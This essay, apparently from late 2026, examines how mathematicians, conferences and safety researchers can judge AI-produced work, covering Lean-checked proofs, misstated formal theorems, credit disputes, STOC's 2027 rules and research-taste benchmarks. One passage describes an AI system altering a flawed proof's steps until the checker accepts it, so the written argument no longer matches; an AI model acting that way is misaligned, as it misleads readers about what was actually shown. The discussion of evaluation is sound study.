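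According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense if the most likely mistake is defining one of the groups wrongly, because the real group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if the theorem only says that every finite simple group is on the list, the proof would still work even if the list included an entry that doesn't belong there.

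Readers also have to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these (13 percent) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

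The written explanation of a proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. An AI system translating a flawed argument can repair or replace steps until Lean accepts the result. The theorem is then proved, but a student who studies the written proof may learn a mistake.

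Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result covers all possible texts, but a mathematician checking whether one theorem has the right definitions needs to resolve only the ambiguities in that theorem. That may take an afternoon, or much longer for a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups.

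### Five experts and the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense as a quantum theory in four-dimensional spacetime. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, remained open in late November.

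OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. The physicist David Gross chaired the committee of five on Yang–Mills. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that for such a problem, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

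The committee therefore spent its time on the theorem's statement. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem of this kind would be too weak if, for example, it established only that some theory satisfies the usual axioms. "Free" quantum theories, in which particles pass through each other without any effect, already satisfy those axioms, and physicists have long known how to construct them.

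The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. To write them, its members had to know in detail what Yang–Mills theory is, but they didn't need to be able to construct it, which nobody had managed. Experts can judge a much stronger performer this way as long as they can say exactly what they want and a computer can check whether they got it. A layperson couldn't have judged the proof this way, because the first theorem had also passed the computer's check.

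The committee also reported that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. A proof checker cannot detect this, because a proof object can show which theorems a step uses but not whose papers the idea came from. Only people who know the literature are likely to notice that a construction resembles an earlier one, and AI systems have read far more of that literature than any of these people have.

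A resemblance between two pieces of work may also not show whether one drew on the other, as with OpenAI's fluid-flow proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work after its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he asked whether OpenAI had picked up its research direction from them. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Checking the proof can't settle the dispute, because it is about who knew what and when.

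### True, but nobody knows why

The papers OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, it is intractable to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those known methods give. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent when she first tried to read the proof, which describe irrelevant citations, a strange recursive construction and "some alien craziness". She had to ask an OpenAI model how strong one central part of the argument was, and the model pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

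The result had a Lean certificate, so Moshkovitz had good reason to believe it before she could follow the proof. Fan Hui understood AlphaGo's move 37 in about ten seconds, but a proof like this may take specialists months to understand. Until they do, they can use the theorem, but they can't learn from its method or judge whether the model found a deep idea or an ugly trick that happened to work.

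Some mathematicians think this isn't progress at all. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) called the October release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Its argument is about the purpose of mathematics and would hold even if all the proofs were correct. The argument is less convincing as a claim that the release doesn't advance the subject, because mathematicians can use a theorem in other work without understanding its proof.

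AI also makes it harder to judge people. A good paper used to be strong evidence that its authors understood the subject, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. It is now a much weaker cue. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. STOC is the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For 2027, its committee adopted several rules as an experiment:

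- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author has to explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but should disclose how.

Submissions to STOC rose despite the limit. There were about 800 in 2025 and apparently about as many in 2026. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list shows 1,665. The total might have been higher still without the limit, but the limit affects only people with more than five papers to submit, so it would not reduce submissions from many new authors with one paper each.

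The video tests whether a human author understands the work, which the paper alone no longer shows. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would last about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, though nobody has to watch them. Authors can also rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. A recorded talk will catch people who have barely read their own paper, but a few live questions would be a better test.

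Universities face the same difficulty when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, asks whether departments will reward good prompting and access to expensive models. If committees start judging authors by their AI disclosures, authors will word the disclosures carefully. Recommendation letters were already hard to interpret because their writers try to sound as positive as they can without lying, and many of the letters now seem to be AI-written.

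Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. The faculty advise departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow also suggests that an AI system could interview candidates, but expects departments would feel queasy about it. Even if the committee could not judge a candidate's AI-written theorem, it can still judge the candidate at the blackboard by asking follow-up questions until the candidate gets stuck.

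### Choosing between research proposals

Mathematicians at least know that the Unique Games proof is valid, but someone comparing two research proposals can't know which would turn out better until people have carried out both, and perhaps not even then. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better proposal in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

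Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, selected for high human agreement. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77 percent of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60 percent.

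With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Fable 5's score is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, although it looks worse than the researchers' score.

These scores measure agreement with people, and it takes an extra assumption to turn them into a measure of good judgement. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the researchers' label picks the proposal that really is better, and let *m* be the model's own share. If their errors are independent, they agree on this share of pairs:

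$$mq+(1-m)(1-q)$$

If the labels and a fresh human judge are equally accurate, 77 percent agreement means each is right about 87 percent of the time. A model that agrees with the labels 60 percent of the time is then right about 64 percent of the time. On this assumption, the researchers are much better judges than the model.

But researchers in one field read the same papers and follow the same trends, so their errors are probably not independent. If they all overrate proposals that use a familiar method, they will agree about those proposals too. A model without this bias would lose points for correctly judging pairs that the researchers got wrong. Discussion can correct errors, but it may also add to the problem, because people can persuade each other of a wrong answer.

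The test can still show whether a model could stand in for today's researchers, for instance by sorting a thousand proposals before people read the best fifty. A model that scores 60 percent could not do this sorting well. The labels can't show that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because the highest possible score is perfect agreement with them. Picking pairs on which the researchers largely agree makes the labels more reliable, but leaves out many of the disputed proposals, where better judgement would be most useful.

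In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged models' research proposals against later publications instead of opinions. They gave the models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. Publications are firmer evidence than scores from 1 to 5, but they record what people chose to work on, so an excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss.

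### When the result has a number

AI systems look much better as researchers when someone can measure the outcome. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model decided what to try next. A model that matched the best expert's score with half the compute was counted as having twice that expert's research taste. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the best expert's taste (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

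Baig and colleagues say that parts of safety research are fairly easy to measure, so people can judge some of it in the same way. They can compare a human idea with an AI idea by trying both, without knowing beforehand which is better or understanding why it works.

In TASTE, by contrast, the experts' opinions were the only standard. So how well people can judge AI depends on both the capability gap and how checkable the task is. By that reasoning, Moshkovitz could be more confident in a proof she couldn't follow than a safety researcher can be in a two-page proposal they fully understand.

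The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed in other ways. Agents that run experiments learn from the results, while a model in TASTE had to choose without trying anything. TasteVal also supplied the problems, so it didn't test whether a model can find a good one, which may be the harder part. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

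Somebody also has to choose the measure. The computing advantage of Sherburn's models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores took more than 14 months to double. In safety research, a score for deception alone would reward a useless model that refuses every request, because it would never deceive anyone. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can give tasks with an easily verified number even to AI systems they don't trust, which would leave them more time to decide which numbers matter.

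To improve the labels in TASTE, someone could carry out both proposals in every pair and have researchers who don't know the original scores compare the results. That would take 184 research projects if no proposal appeared twice, which may be affordable now that AI agents can do much of the work. The results would settle pairs where each project aims to reduce a measurable failure. They would be less informative about a proposal for detecting deception in future systems, because a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and nobody can test it on those yet.
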